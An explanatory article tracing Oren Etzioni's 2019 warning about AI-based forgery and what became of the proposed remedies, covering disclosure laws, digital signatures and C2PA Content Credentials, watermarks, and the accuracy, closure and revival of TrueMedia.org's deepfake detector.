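# Oren Etzioni's 2019 essay "How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?" and what became of its remedies

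## What did Etzioni warn of in 2019, and what did he propose?

The American computer scientist Oren Etzioni published the essay "How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?" in *Harvard Business Review* on 1 March 2019. AI-based forgery is text, images, audio, video or online identities made or altered with AI and passed off as authentic. In 2024 Etzioni founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that offered a free detector of political fakes. Its press page, *In the media*, lists the essay alongside coverage of the detector. This account of the essay relies on Etzioni's other statements and on works that discuss the essay, not on its text.

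Etzioni was a professor at the University of Washington and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a Seattle research institute that the philanthropist Paul Allen created. He ran it from 2013 until late 2022, according to The Conference Board's *Oren Etzioni*. He publicly doubted that superintelligent machines threaten humanity, and explained why in an October 2017 lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, which separated intelligence from autonomy. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the game of Go in 2016, plays superbly but cannot decide to play a different game. A computer virus has no intelligence, but does damage because it copies itself from machine to machine. He concluded that AI is a tool, "a fancy pencil", and that people choose what to draw with it.

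Warning about forgery is consistent with that view. Forgery requires only a person with bad aims and a working tool, while the superintelligence scenario requires a machine with its own aims. Etzioni said much the same in a public conversation in 2024, which Price (2024) wrote up in *Q&A*. When asked why he, an optimist, had turned towards guardrails, he answered that the technology had started working and that he was still an optimist.

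### Fakes, and doubts about what is real

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone generates or alters with AI, usually to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word comes from the username of a Reddit poster who uploaded pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Its usage has never settled, and *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), a literature review, lists scores of definitions, some limited to face-swapped video and one that includes fake consumer reviews.

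Three remedies recur in the debate. Detection means judging from a file's contents whether AI made or altered it. Authentication means proving where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since. A disclosure rule is a legal duty to tell people when content is AI-generated or when they are dealing with an AI.

Forgery can damage trust both when people believe fakes and when they start to dismiss what is real. Anyone embarrassed by a genuine recording can then claim it is fake, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Jay Stokes, a Microsoft researcher, also warned, at a workshop whose proceedings include the National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019), that the mere existence of deepfakes lets someone claim that an incriminating photograph is false.

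Making people less credulous can increase the liar's dividend. At the workshop, the computer scientist Yevgeniy Vorobeychik wondered whether society would be healthier if everyone agreed that digital content is untrustworthy. Delip Rao of AI Foundation, which was building detection tools, doubted that people could live like that. Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa added that trusting nothing might harm society more than the occasional deepfake.

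### What AI could forge in early 2019

Much of the progress in fake images and video came from the generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Forged Authenticity* (Collins, 2019), a policy brief from a risk-governance centre in Lausanne, explains how a GAN's two models work. The generator learns from real samples to produce imitations, and the discriminator tries to distinguish the imitations from the real samples. Each model's results go to the other as feedback, and both improve until the discriminator can do no better than guess. Stokes told the workshop that fake faces from 2014 were small, fuzzy and mostly black and white, but that five years later they were sharp and in full colour.

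Costs had fallen sharply too. According to Collins, a computer that could train a standard image-recognition network on a million pictures in a few hours cost about $120,000 to buy, while a rented cloud system could do it within eight minutes for less than $50. With user-friendly software, forgers needed little skill. Pornography made up 96% of the 14,678 deepfake videos in a 2019 count that Collins cites, but political abuse had already begun. Knowable Magazine's *Synthetic media* describes the case of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whose face appeared in a pornographic deepfake that went viral in April 2018.

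AI-generated text was a newer concern. On 14 February 2019, two weeks before Etzioni's essay, the research lab OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The lab worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, abuse and spam, so it released the model in stages, starting with a smaller version and holding back the full one for months. After trying the system, MIT Technology Review reported in *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish* that much of the output was gibberish that seemed coherent on the surface, but that some was remarkably realistic. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* later judged that the model could credibly mimic that newspaper, but that a propagandist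 would be more likely to imitate fringe outlets.

Rao was less impressed. He told the workshop that GPT-2 could not stay on topic and that its text was easy to spot because it used predictable words more often than human writers do. He said a forger could do better by changing a few details in a real article. His team had automated this for about $100, compared with an estimated $43,000 to train a model like GPT-2. He also doubted that more data and computing power would fix the incoherence, but the larger models of the next few years proved him wrong.

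### The warning, and who gave it earlier

Etzioni warned in 2019 that a new breed of AI would accelerate the spread of disinformation online, according to an April 2024 New York Times profile, *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes*. His reasoning is easier to follow in a May 2018 article, *Google's lifelike new assistant opens up a creepy Pandora's box* (Etzioni and Schoenick, 2018). Google had just shown off Duplex, an assistant that books appointments by telephone in a voice that is hard to tell from a person's. Etzioni and Schoenick considered Duplex harmless compared with Twitter bots copied from real users' accounts, synthetic video of Barack Obama, and face-swapped pornography whose victims had no legal recourse. They also expected malicious AI to pose as friends or trusted institutions and cheat people out of money or personal information.

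These cases all involve impersonation, and social media gave the problem its scale. Etzioni and Schoenick, who was AI2's communications director, cited Facebook's estimate that Russian-backed fake news had potentially reached half of the 250 million Americans eligible to vote. In the 2024 conversation that Price wrote up, Etzioni said his basic concern was that people can no longer tell real from fake, combined with how fast material spreads on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. He also asked whether deepfakes could erode trust and put people off voting. Both sources discuss people whom a fake deceives or discourages, and neither mentions the liar's dividend, in which someone dismisses a genuine recording as fake.

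The Times profile generously calls Etzioni "one of the first researchers" to give the 2019 warning, but others had raised related concerns earlier. The AI researcher Toby Walsh had asked in 2016 that machines identify themselves, and Etzioni credited him for it. Chesney and Citron published their paper on deepfakes, privacy and democracy in 2018. OpenAI contributed that year to a report on the malicious use of AI that covered misinformation. In September 2018 several members of Congress wrote to the Director of National Intelligence, asking for an assessment of the threat from "hyper-realistic digital forgeries". Slashdot's *US Lawmakers Say AI Deepfakes Have the Potential To Disrupt Every Facet* relayed the news from The Verge. *Deepfake videos could destroy trust in society*, published in The Conversation on 6 February 2019, three weeks before Etzioni's essay, called for more open and decentralised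 systems of trust.

Etzioni was ahead of the general public. In November 2019, a New York Times headline invited readers to spot the deepfake, and Brookings' *Is seeing still believing?* remarks that few would have understood it a year before. Specialists disagreed about how much to fear deepfakes. Stokes reported a view that they would stay within certain communities and do little serious damage, partly because posting one draws attention to the culprit. At the other extreme, Collins cites the security scholar Herb Lin, who drew parallels with climate change and nuclear war.

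### The remedies

Law is the remedy with the longest trail in Etzioni's writing. It begins with an opinion article in the New York Times of September 2017, which a Kansas newspaper reprinted as The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Slowing AI down would only let China overtake the United States, he argued, so governments should regulate the tangible effects of AI systems and leave the field itself alone. He offered three rules in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated* reproduces them:

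- An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.
- It must clearly disclose that it is not human.
- It cannot keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

When he restated the disclosure rule in his lecture a month later, his examples were bots that had posed as people on Facebook and Twitter during the 2016 election. They did not yet include forged recordings. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, which he wrote with his father, Amitai Etzioni, for Issues in Science and Technology in 2017, opens with fears of autonomous weapons, lost jobs and robots that subjugate humanity, and does not list forged recordings among them.

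In the Duplex article, Etzioni and Schoenick extended the duty of disclosure from AI systems to the content they produce, demanding that "any AI-based content should be clearly labeled as such". They compared this to the mandatory labelling of genetically modified food. Of Etzioni's proposals before the 2019 essay, this one bears most directly on forged media.

In December 2018 Etzioni argued for regulation in a printed debate in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. *Point* (2018) proposes five guidelines for AI applications: no AI weapons, full legal responsibility for operators, disclosure, privacy, and no increase in existing bias. He wanted existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to apply them, since he thought a single new AI regulator would probably be unworkable. The disclosure guideline again covered only bots and did not mention labels on pictures or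 video. On responsibility, Etzioni wrote that "the AI did it" is no defence, and that fault may lie with the owner or the manufacturer. Under that principle, a person who uses software to fake a recording is as responsible as if they had faked it by hand.

He repeated both ideas in July 2019, when he and his AI2 colleague Nicole DeCario proposed material for a treaty in The Hill. Their proposals in *We have the basis for an international AI treaty* include operator responsibility and an AI's duty to disclose that it is not human.

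Forgers will not comply with a disclosure rule. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who chaired the workshop's panel, said that proposals for AI systems to declare themselves are too optimistic about goodwill around the world. Moore answered that the law can still punish intent, as it does when someone impersonates a police officer. Kambhampati agreed, but did not expect laws to work at the scale of the internet. Both points seem right. A disclosure rule binds a company like Google, which is easy to identify and find, but an anonymous forger can be punished only after somebody has recognised the forgery and traced it.

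Detectors are meant to recognise forgeries that carry no label. Etzioni did not propose them in the lecture, the two 2018 articles or the treaty article, so his later work is better evidence of his interest in them. His institute, AI2, did work on the problem. GeekWire reported on Grover, a neural network from AI2 and the University of Washington that wrote fake news in order to help catch it. Yejin Choi, the project's lead author, reasoned that whoever has the best generator of fake news also has the best detector.

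Detectors at the time were fragile. Researchers had noticed in 2018 that people in deepfake videos rarely blink, and Stokes expected forgers to fix that soon. Rao's team, working with the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model on more than half a million faces from 1,000 videos. Its accuracy varied with the method of forgery and fell as files became more compressed, because compression leaves traces similar to those of a GAN. Fine-tuning on as few as a dozen images could adapt a detector to a new kind of fake, but only if someone had examples of it. Rao also worried about false alarms, since they undermine trust in the tool. Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech called the contest an arms race and asked whether it might be better to stop trying to detect fakes.

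There is even less evidence on authentication. Etzioni did not mention digital signatures, or any other proof of a file's origin, in the lecture or those three articles, so they give no basis for crediting him with a particular scheme. Other people were already discussing digital signatures. Stokes described signatures tied to the individual camera or microphone that made a recording, and Kambhampati raised the possibility of requiring a signature from a trusted source on all media.

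Kambhampati made the case more fully later in 2019, in The Hill's *Perception won't be reality, once AI can manipulate what we see*. Detectors exploit flaws in current forgeries, such as inconsistent backgrounds or lip movements that do not match the speaker's habits. He expected those flaws to disappear, leaving fakes that neither people nor AI could spot. He concluded that people would have to insist on cryptographic proof of where a recording came from. He expected detection to help only in the short term, even though he was then chief AI officer of AI Foundation, which had just released a detection platform for the 2020 elections.

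## Can digital signatures show which media are real?

The cryptographic proof that Kambhampati called for in 2019 relies on digital signatures, which are much older than deepfakes. A digital signature is a code that someone makes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a file and whether it has changed. Web browsers use the technique to confirm that a bank's site belongs to the bank. Honest sources can likewise use signatures to vouch for their own material.

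### How a changed frame gives itself away

Signing starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the whole file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. A file's hash is the same every time it is computed, unless the file changes, and changing even one bit gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

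The signer also needs a pair of keys, generated together by software. The private key stays secret, ideally inside a chip that never releases it, and the public key is available to everyone. The signer's device combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which travels with the file. The viewer's software then computes the hash again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

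Suppose a broadcaster signs a one-minute video of a speech, and a forger redraws the speaker's mouth in only one of its 1,500 frames. The viewer's software hashes the altered video and gets a new number. The broadcaster's signature does not match that number, so the check fails. The forger cannot make a matching signature without the broadcaster's private key. The forger could sign the altered video with another key, but the check would then show a different signer. If the forger deleted the signature, the video would have no signer to vouch for it.

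All this depends on knowing who owns which key. A certificate authority issues certificates that link public keys to their owners, and the viewer's software has a list of authorities to trust. A valid signature then proves that the holder of a certain key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real. A camera signs a photograph of a staged arrest the same way it signs one of a real arrest, and a genuine photograph can circulate with a false caption.

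### From one signature to a chain of edits

Any edit to a signed file breaks the original signature, even if the edit is honest. Content Credentials, an open standard for attaching signed records of origin and editing to media files, is meant to solve this problem. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body within the Linux Foundation.

According to C2PA (2025), each signed record, or manifest, has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a camera took it or that AI generated it. A claim gathers the assertions, and a signature seals the claim. Every manifest must contain a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the manifest to the file.

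If a picture editor crops a signed photograph, software that supports the standard checks the camera's manifest and records the result. It then writes and signs a new manifest for the cropped version, listing the original as its "parent". If a designer puts the cropped photograph into a collage, the collage's manifest lists it as a "component". The record has a gap wherever someone uses a tool that does not support the standard. A later signer can start a new record, but viewers must then rely on that signer's account of what came before.

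C2PA lets viewers check whether a file's recorded history is intact and who signed it, but does not promise that the history is true. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), which advises organisations, distinguishes two good results. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the file or its record, though the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list.

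### Adoption by 2026

Camera makers added support for the standard before phone makers did. Leica and Nikon began in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Samsung's Galaxy S25 attached credentials only to photographs edited with AI, so ordinary photographs had no proof of origin. Google's Pixel 10 brought the standard to millions of people in 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, which also mentions a Sony video camera that signs footage. Sony's service for photographers still covered only photographs in December 2026, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

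C2PA began certifying products in June 2025. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had been certified, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Other products use the standard without certification. LinkedIn and YouTube display credentials, and Google Messages on Android began to do so in 2026. The app shows a file's attached history but does not judge whether the file is real or fake (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). The British government announced in October 2026 that it is also trying out credentials (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*).

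The largest figure comes from TikTok, which has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). That total combines credentials with watermarks and labels that creators add themselves, and it counts AI content rather than authentic recordings. None of these figures measures the share of online photographs and videos that carry a signature.

Many advocates of digital signatures sell related products. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, lists Adobe, Google, Sony, Truepic and the BBC among the members of C2PA's steering committee. Adobe sells an authentication product to businesses, Sony sells cameras that sign what they record, and Truepic sells image authentication. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Truepic's communications chief, Ibrahim (2026), argues that AI systems should make consequential decisions only from verified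 images, but concedes that authentication is no "silver bullet". These commercial interests are a reason for caution about predictions that everyone will soon use signatures, though they do not weaken the cryptography.

### Watermarks mark the other side

A watermark here is a pattern hidden in a file's pixels or sound, such as the one Google's SynthID adds to AI output. Unlike a signature, which can identify a genuine source, this kind of watermark identifies output from an AI company that has agreed to mark it. A forger can use a model that doesn't add one, so a missing watermark does not show that a picture is real.

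Watermarks can survive a screenshot or a re-recording, which would separate a file from its signed record. But they hold very little information, and attackers can sometimes remove or imitate them. Reading a watermark also involves recognising a faint pattern, so the result can be uncertain, while checking a signature gives a definite yes or no.

A detector's mistakes can hurt honest people. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's SynthID detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they were not. If they were right, the detector had cast doubt on real pictures. Google then updated the tool.

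### Lost signatures and stolen keys

Critics of signatures often point out that platforms strip them. Social media sites routinely resize and compress uploads, which discards the manifest (the signed record) or breaks its link to the file. C2PA addresses this by keeping a copy of the manifest in an online store. Software can then find the copy through a watermark that carries an identifying number, or through a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, this fingerprint tolerates small changes, so it can match the wrong picture, and C2PA recommends that a person review the results. The method works only if the signer stored a copy and someone looks for it.

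Text is harder to protect. C2PA's 2025 paper listed text among the formats that could not hold an embedded record, but version 2.3 of the standard, released in February 2026, added plain text documents. This helps with a complete press release, but if a reader copies one sentence of it into a message, the original hash will not match that sentence. A doubtful reader can look for the signed original, but that does not help if the quotation was invented and has no original.

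Attackers can also steal signing keys. Jang (2025) recounts in *Signing Right Away* that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted private keys from Canon and Nikon camera firmware, which compromised both makers' authentication systems. Even if the key is safe, the software will sign fake footage that it receives in place of the camera's, a problem that Jang, who proposes a rival design, calls "garbage in, gospel out". In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) displayed an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's Pixel camera app. Producing the signature did not require extracting the key, and the app had the highest security rating that C2PA's certification programme defines.

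A company can respond to a breach by revoking its certificates. Nikon did this after a camera flaw allowed fakes to get valid signatures, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Content Credentials*. Revocation is only a partial remedy, because a fake can do damage before anyone notices it.

The other part is to sign earlier. In September 2026 Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple argues that signing at the end of a phone's image processing leaves too many chances to tamper with the picture, so the sensor signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them. Apple's timestamp service also establishes the earliest and latest times the picture could have been taken. If the owner wants a viewable version, the phone sends the signed pixels, or "digital negative", to Apple's servers, which check them,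 do minimal processing and add Apple's signature.

Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls Apple's feature the most reliable method yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality. Gregory works for the human rights group WITNESS, which helped build an earlier tool for verified photography, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Forgers could still try the old trick of pointing a trusted camera at a screen that shows a fake. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this problem soon after the announcement. Apple analyses the sensor data for fraud, but Gregory notes that its paper does not specify whether this covers pictures of screens. Sony offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional. Stronger hardware therefore makes forgery harder, but a signature still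 does not prove that the pictured event happened.

### Everything without a signature

Almost all photographs from before 2022 lack credentials, and so do most leaks. An archive can sign an old recording today and add a trusted timestamp to prove that the file already existed. This protects the recording against later alterations, but doesn't show whether it was altered in the decades before. Anonymous material needs a signature that authenticates the device without identifying the person.

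Treating a missing signature as a sign of forgery is therefore unsafe. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, is more hopeful in *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’* (Smith, 2025). He compares signatures to HTTPS, the system that lets browsers verify websites. People now distrust a banking site without HTTPS, and he thinks they should be equally sceptical of an image without cryptographic proof once signing has become the default.

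A missing signature is a good reason for suspicion only when nearly all genuine media are signed. Suppose that one image in 100 is a forgery, that no forgery has a trusted signature, and that 5% of genuine images do. About 1% of the unsigned images are then forgeries, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. If 99% of genuine images were signed, about half of the unsigned ones would be forgeries. Websites reached that point partly because a bank controls its own site, whereas a photographer cannot stop a platform from removing the signature from a file. Until signing is close to universal, Bores's advice could increase the liar's dividend, since anyone caught on an unsigned recording could cite the missing signature as a reason to doubt it.

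Making signatures compulsory would close the gap faster, but it would hurt people who have good reasons to hide or no access to the tools. Gregory warned in Mozilla's Internet Health Report in 2019 that obligatory tools "could be weaponized" against them. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells an example from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software with Content Credentials because her distributors require it, and she enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. Later she wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. The footage could reveal who she is, even though she used no AI.

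Defenders can reply that Content Credentials are optional by design and that a signature need not name a person. Apple's system puts the same company signature on every finished image, so outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from one phone. According to a passage quoted in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026), Apple must still keep a private record linking photographs to sensors so that it can revoke fakes. Photographers therefore have to trust Apple with that record. Anonymity also does not solve the problem of exclusion, because a witness who films an attack on a cheap phone has no Apple signature to show.

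## What did TrueMedia.org build, and how well did it work?

A detector can examine any recording, including the many that have no digital signature. By 2023 researchers and companies had built plenty of detectors, but journalists and voters had little access to them. TrueMedia.org made a set of them available on a free website for the 2024 elections.

### A detector for an election year

Etzioni traced the idea for TrueMedia.org to a meeting in summer 2023 with President Joe Biden, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and several AI specialists. According to the interview transcript in Madrona's *IA Summit 2024*, he went to pitch an exciting idea and left "very scared about deepfakes". He then surveyed the tools that election officials and news organisations could use, and found "a desert". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run a detection programme, and other detectors were free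 to download, but people without technical skills could run few of them.

Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, paid for the project through his foundation, Camp.org. His donation covered the whole first year, according to Kim, a team member, in *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*. The launch announcement of 31 January 2024 echoed the title of Etzioni's 2019 essay with the line "The cost of AI-based forgery has plunged sharply", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *TrueMedia.org aims to use AI to fight political deepfakes* (2024). The group asked the public to send in political deepfakes to help train the tool, which it planned to release within two months.

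Media organisations got access in April. On 18 September, seven weeks before the American election, TrueMedia (2024) opened the tool to everyone.

### What happened to a submitted link

In October 2024, a reporter who found a suspicious video of a candidate on TikTok could paste its link into TrueMedia.org's website or upload the file. On X, she could also tag TrueMedia's bot under a post. If someone had already submitted the same video, the site returned the stored result at once instead of running the detectors again. A new video took about a minute.

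The system passed a new video to several detectors. Most came from technical partners, according to TrueMedia's *FAQ*, and GeekWire reported that the team had built six itself. Some looked for signs that a forger had swapped, blended or re-enacted a face. Others looked for traces of particular image generators, such as Midjourney, or for odd variations in pixels and colour. Audio detectors checked for a cloned or altered voice.

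Software then combined the results into one verdict. Red meant fairly high confidence that the video was fake, and yellow meant uncertainty. The reporter could also see each detector's score, including whether four detectors had rated the video fake and a fifth had not. Human analysts then checked the answer to each query. The team also used submissions to train its models further.

TrueMedia.org's detectors looked for discontinuities, so they could wrongly flag as suspicious a heavily edited video with many quick cuts, a style common on TikTok. The service also did not accept nude images or images of children, so it could not help schools with faked nudes of pupils.

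### Why it combined detectors, and what it left to others

Etzioni said that the combination was substantially more accurate than any single detector. This can happen when detectors make different mistakes. For example, if three detectors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right on 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three fail on the same items, the vote is no better than one detector.

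Developers therefore try to combine different kinds of detectors. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a system from their company, BitMind, that averages the outputs of four image models with different designs, training methods and input sizes. They expected each model to pick up different quirks of the image generators, so that averaging would weaken any misleading ones. But they found that averaging can dilute the strongest model's answer on badly degraded images. Combining detectors also widens coverage. If a forger lays a cloned voice over genuine footage, an audio detector may catch it even though a face detector has nothing to find.

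TrueMedia judged only whether AI had made or manipulated a file. Etzioni called this "a technical distinction" and left users to judge the file's political meaning. He thought fact-checking was a slippery slope, since a claim can mislead without being plainly false, and he knew some people would suspect a Seattle nonprofit of political bias. TrueMedia would therefore flag a harmless parody with a cloned voice but not a real photograph of an old riot with a false new caption. Digital signatures have a similar limit.

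### The 90% claim and the team's own study

In autumn 2024, Etzioni said the service was "well above 90%" accurate on real submissions, but in the conversation that Price wrote up, he said that 90% still meant plenty of errors and compared the tool to a weather forecast. Neither account covers how the team counted yellow results, or whether the system made more mistakes on fakes or on genuine items.

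The best evidence on the underlying detectors comes from TrueMedia's own team. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Etzioni co-authored, tested detectors on material that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The material came from TrueMedia's users and from X posts that other users had marked as potentially manipulated. The collection includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. For images and video, the team kept only items with realistic faces.

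Seven people labelled the items. They traced original sources with reverse image searches, consulted fact-checkers and looked for flaws such as lip movements that did not match the speech. They left out any item they could not classify. The team leader rechecked a random tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of those for video, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images. Chandra and colleagues concluded that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy on the collection.

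The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The open-source detectors had scored close to 1 on the older academic datasets their makers had reported results for. On the 2024 material, most did little better than guessing.

| Medium | Reported average fall in AUC, open-source detectors | Best open-source AUC | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
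|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 50% | 0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 48% | 0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 45% | 0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so a detector whose AUC falls by half, from 1 to 0.5, has lost all its skill. The video figure may be too high, because the study's individual scores for three video detectors imply an average fall of about 41%. Even so, the best of the three dropped from 0.96 to 0.63.

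The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven of TrueMedia's partners, including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop. TrueMedia's contracts required it to keep their individual results anonymous. The best commercial models clearly beat the open-source ones, but none reached 90% accuracy. Their audio scores are probably too high, because when labellers could not trace a clip's source, they called it fake only if they could hear signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors had also flagged it.

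Some of the detectors' weaknesses would be easy for a forger to exploit. Even after the team retrained the open-source audio detectors on part of the collection, background music cut their accuracy by about 18 percentage points and made them miss many more fakes. Video detectors struggled when only some of the faces were fake, or when the forger changed an object or a place but no faces.

These results do not disprove Etzioni's claim, because the study tested detectors one at a time and did not report the accuracy of TrueMedia's combined verdict. But if the best video detector was right 78% of the time, combining detectors had to add 12 points to reach 90%. The three-detector example gains almost 10 points, but only because its detectors make independent mistakes, and real detectors tend to fail on the same files. The claim is plausible for audio and less so for video, unless the claimed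 accuracy included the analysts' corrections.

The gap between free and paid detectors was smaller than the study suggested, at least for images. Chandra and colleagues had retrained a simple open-source method on 60% of the images and measured 63% accuracy on the rest, barely better than the 61% they would have got by calling every image fake. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Georgia Tech graduate students Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tried the same approach with three standard image models. They retrained each network in full instead of only its last layer, and adjusted how fast it learned. The best two reached 81% accuracy, one point below the best commercial detector. Their best model could also catch more than 30% of the fakes without flagging any genuine images in the test.

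### What 90% accuracy means for a flagged item

Even a detector that is right 90% of the time can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are fake, and the detector is right 90% of the time on both fake and genuine items. It flags 45 of the fakes and 95 of the 950 genuine items, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

The proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the items are fake. People sent TrueMedia files that already looked suspicious, and about 61% of the images in its study were fake. At that share, about 93% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A platform that scanned every upload would probably be closer to the first case. However, the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*.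 At that share, 90% of the flags would be correct.

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which an item counts as fake. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. When Miyachi and Uys set BitMind's system to flag only 1% of genuine videos in the TrueMedia collection, it caught 24% of the fake ones. Among the 1,000 items, that setting would flag about 12 fakes and 10 genuine items, and miss 38 fakes. TrueMedia's human analysts were therefore an important part of the design, since they could examine the flagged items before anyone called a real recording fake.

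### Detection in 2026

Detectors have become better at spotting the fakes of 2024. An April 2026 version of BitMind's system scored an AUC of 0.915 on TrueMedia's images and 0.822 on its videos, slightly above the best commercial results in the original study. BitMind sells the system and ran the test itself, though it published its testing software and the unfavorable 24% figure.

Newer fakes remain a problem for older detectors. *PulseGuard* (2026) reports a retest of an earlier detector that looks for traces of a heartbeat in a face. The detector's AUC had been 0.999 on face-swap videos from around 2020, but it was 0.576 on newer talking-face fakes, with results at or below chance for three of the seven forgery methods. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) reports that leading detectors also failed on its new collection unless retrained. Farid has said that deepfakes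 now get past tools he built himself (Iowa Public Radio, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes*, 2026).

The cause is that each generator leaves its own traces, and a detector trained on one set may not recognise another. The *MNW benchmark* (2025), from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, therefore collects more than 50,000 items from as many generators as possible and is meant to add new generators as they appear. BitMind instead runs a continuous competition in which some participants earn rewards for fakes that fool the current detectors, and others compete to build the detector that catches the most. Later versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video on media from generators that were not in an older version's training data. Frequent retraining helps, but it needs continued funding.

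Political fakes have features that make them hard to detect. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, most of them about American politics. Academic and government detectors reached an AUC of at most about 0.75. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, and most detectors did markedly worse on video than on images. Social media sites had compressed many of the files, and the pictures often showed crowds, memes or a mixture of real and fake elements, unlike the clear faces in laboratory collections.

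Headline accuracy figures can hide these weaknesses. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately hard images, 79 of them fake, so a program that called every image fake would score 79%. Commercial detectors typically did best, followed by general-purpose AI models that can read images, and then by open-source detectors. Several detectors that were good at scoring fakes above genuine images still classified images poorly at the cut-off their makers had chosen. The test has only 21 genuine images, too few to estimate the rate of false alarms precisely.

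After a June 2026 workshop with journalists, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published advice for newsrooms. Its *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) warns against treating detection tools as definitive classifiers of real and fake. TrueMedia's yellow verdicts and human reviewers fit that advice.

### Closure and revival

TrueMedia announced on 7 January 2025 that it would close the service, and users kept access until 13 January. The service had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips, according to TrueMedia's *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). That is a little over 200 a day for the nine months since April. Etzioni had said in October that thousands of organisations were using the tool.

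Etzioni told GeekWire that the high cost of running the service contributed to the decision to close it. About 15 people worked on it, including volunteers and interns. Fees for commercial detectors may also have been a large expense, since Chandra and colleagues found it too expensive to run every commercial model on their whole collection. The group considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but decided this would not fit its charter. Etzioni had conceived TrueMedia as a project for 2024 and called the closure "a natural ending point".

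On 27 January, according to TrueMedia's *Open source release* (2025), the team released its detection models, the website's code and the X bot under a licence that also allows commercial use. Anyone could now build a similar site, but TrueMedia could not release its partners' detectors, so a successor would have to obtain its own access to them. The team also made its 2024 test collection available to verified researchers. It had kept its database private while the service was running because it feared leaks to forgers and did not want other developers to train on its test material.

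Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy took over the project later in 2025. Lisa Singh, a Georgetown computer scientist, directs it. Sejin Paik, TrueMedia's former product manager, leads product work and applied research. Etzioni became an informal adviser, and Camp's foundation still supports the work. GeekWire reported that the service would be back online before the end of 2025.

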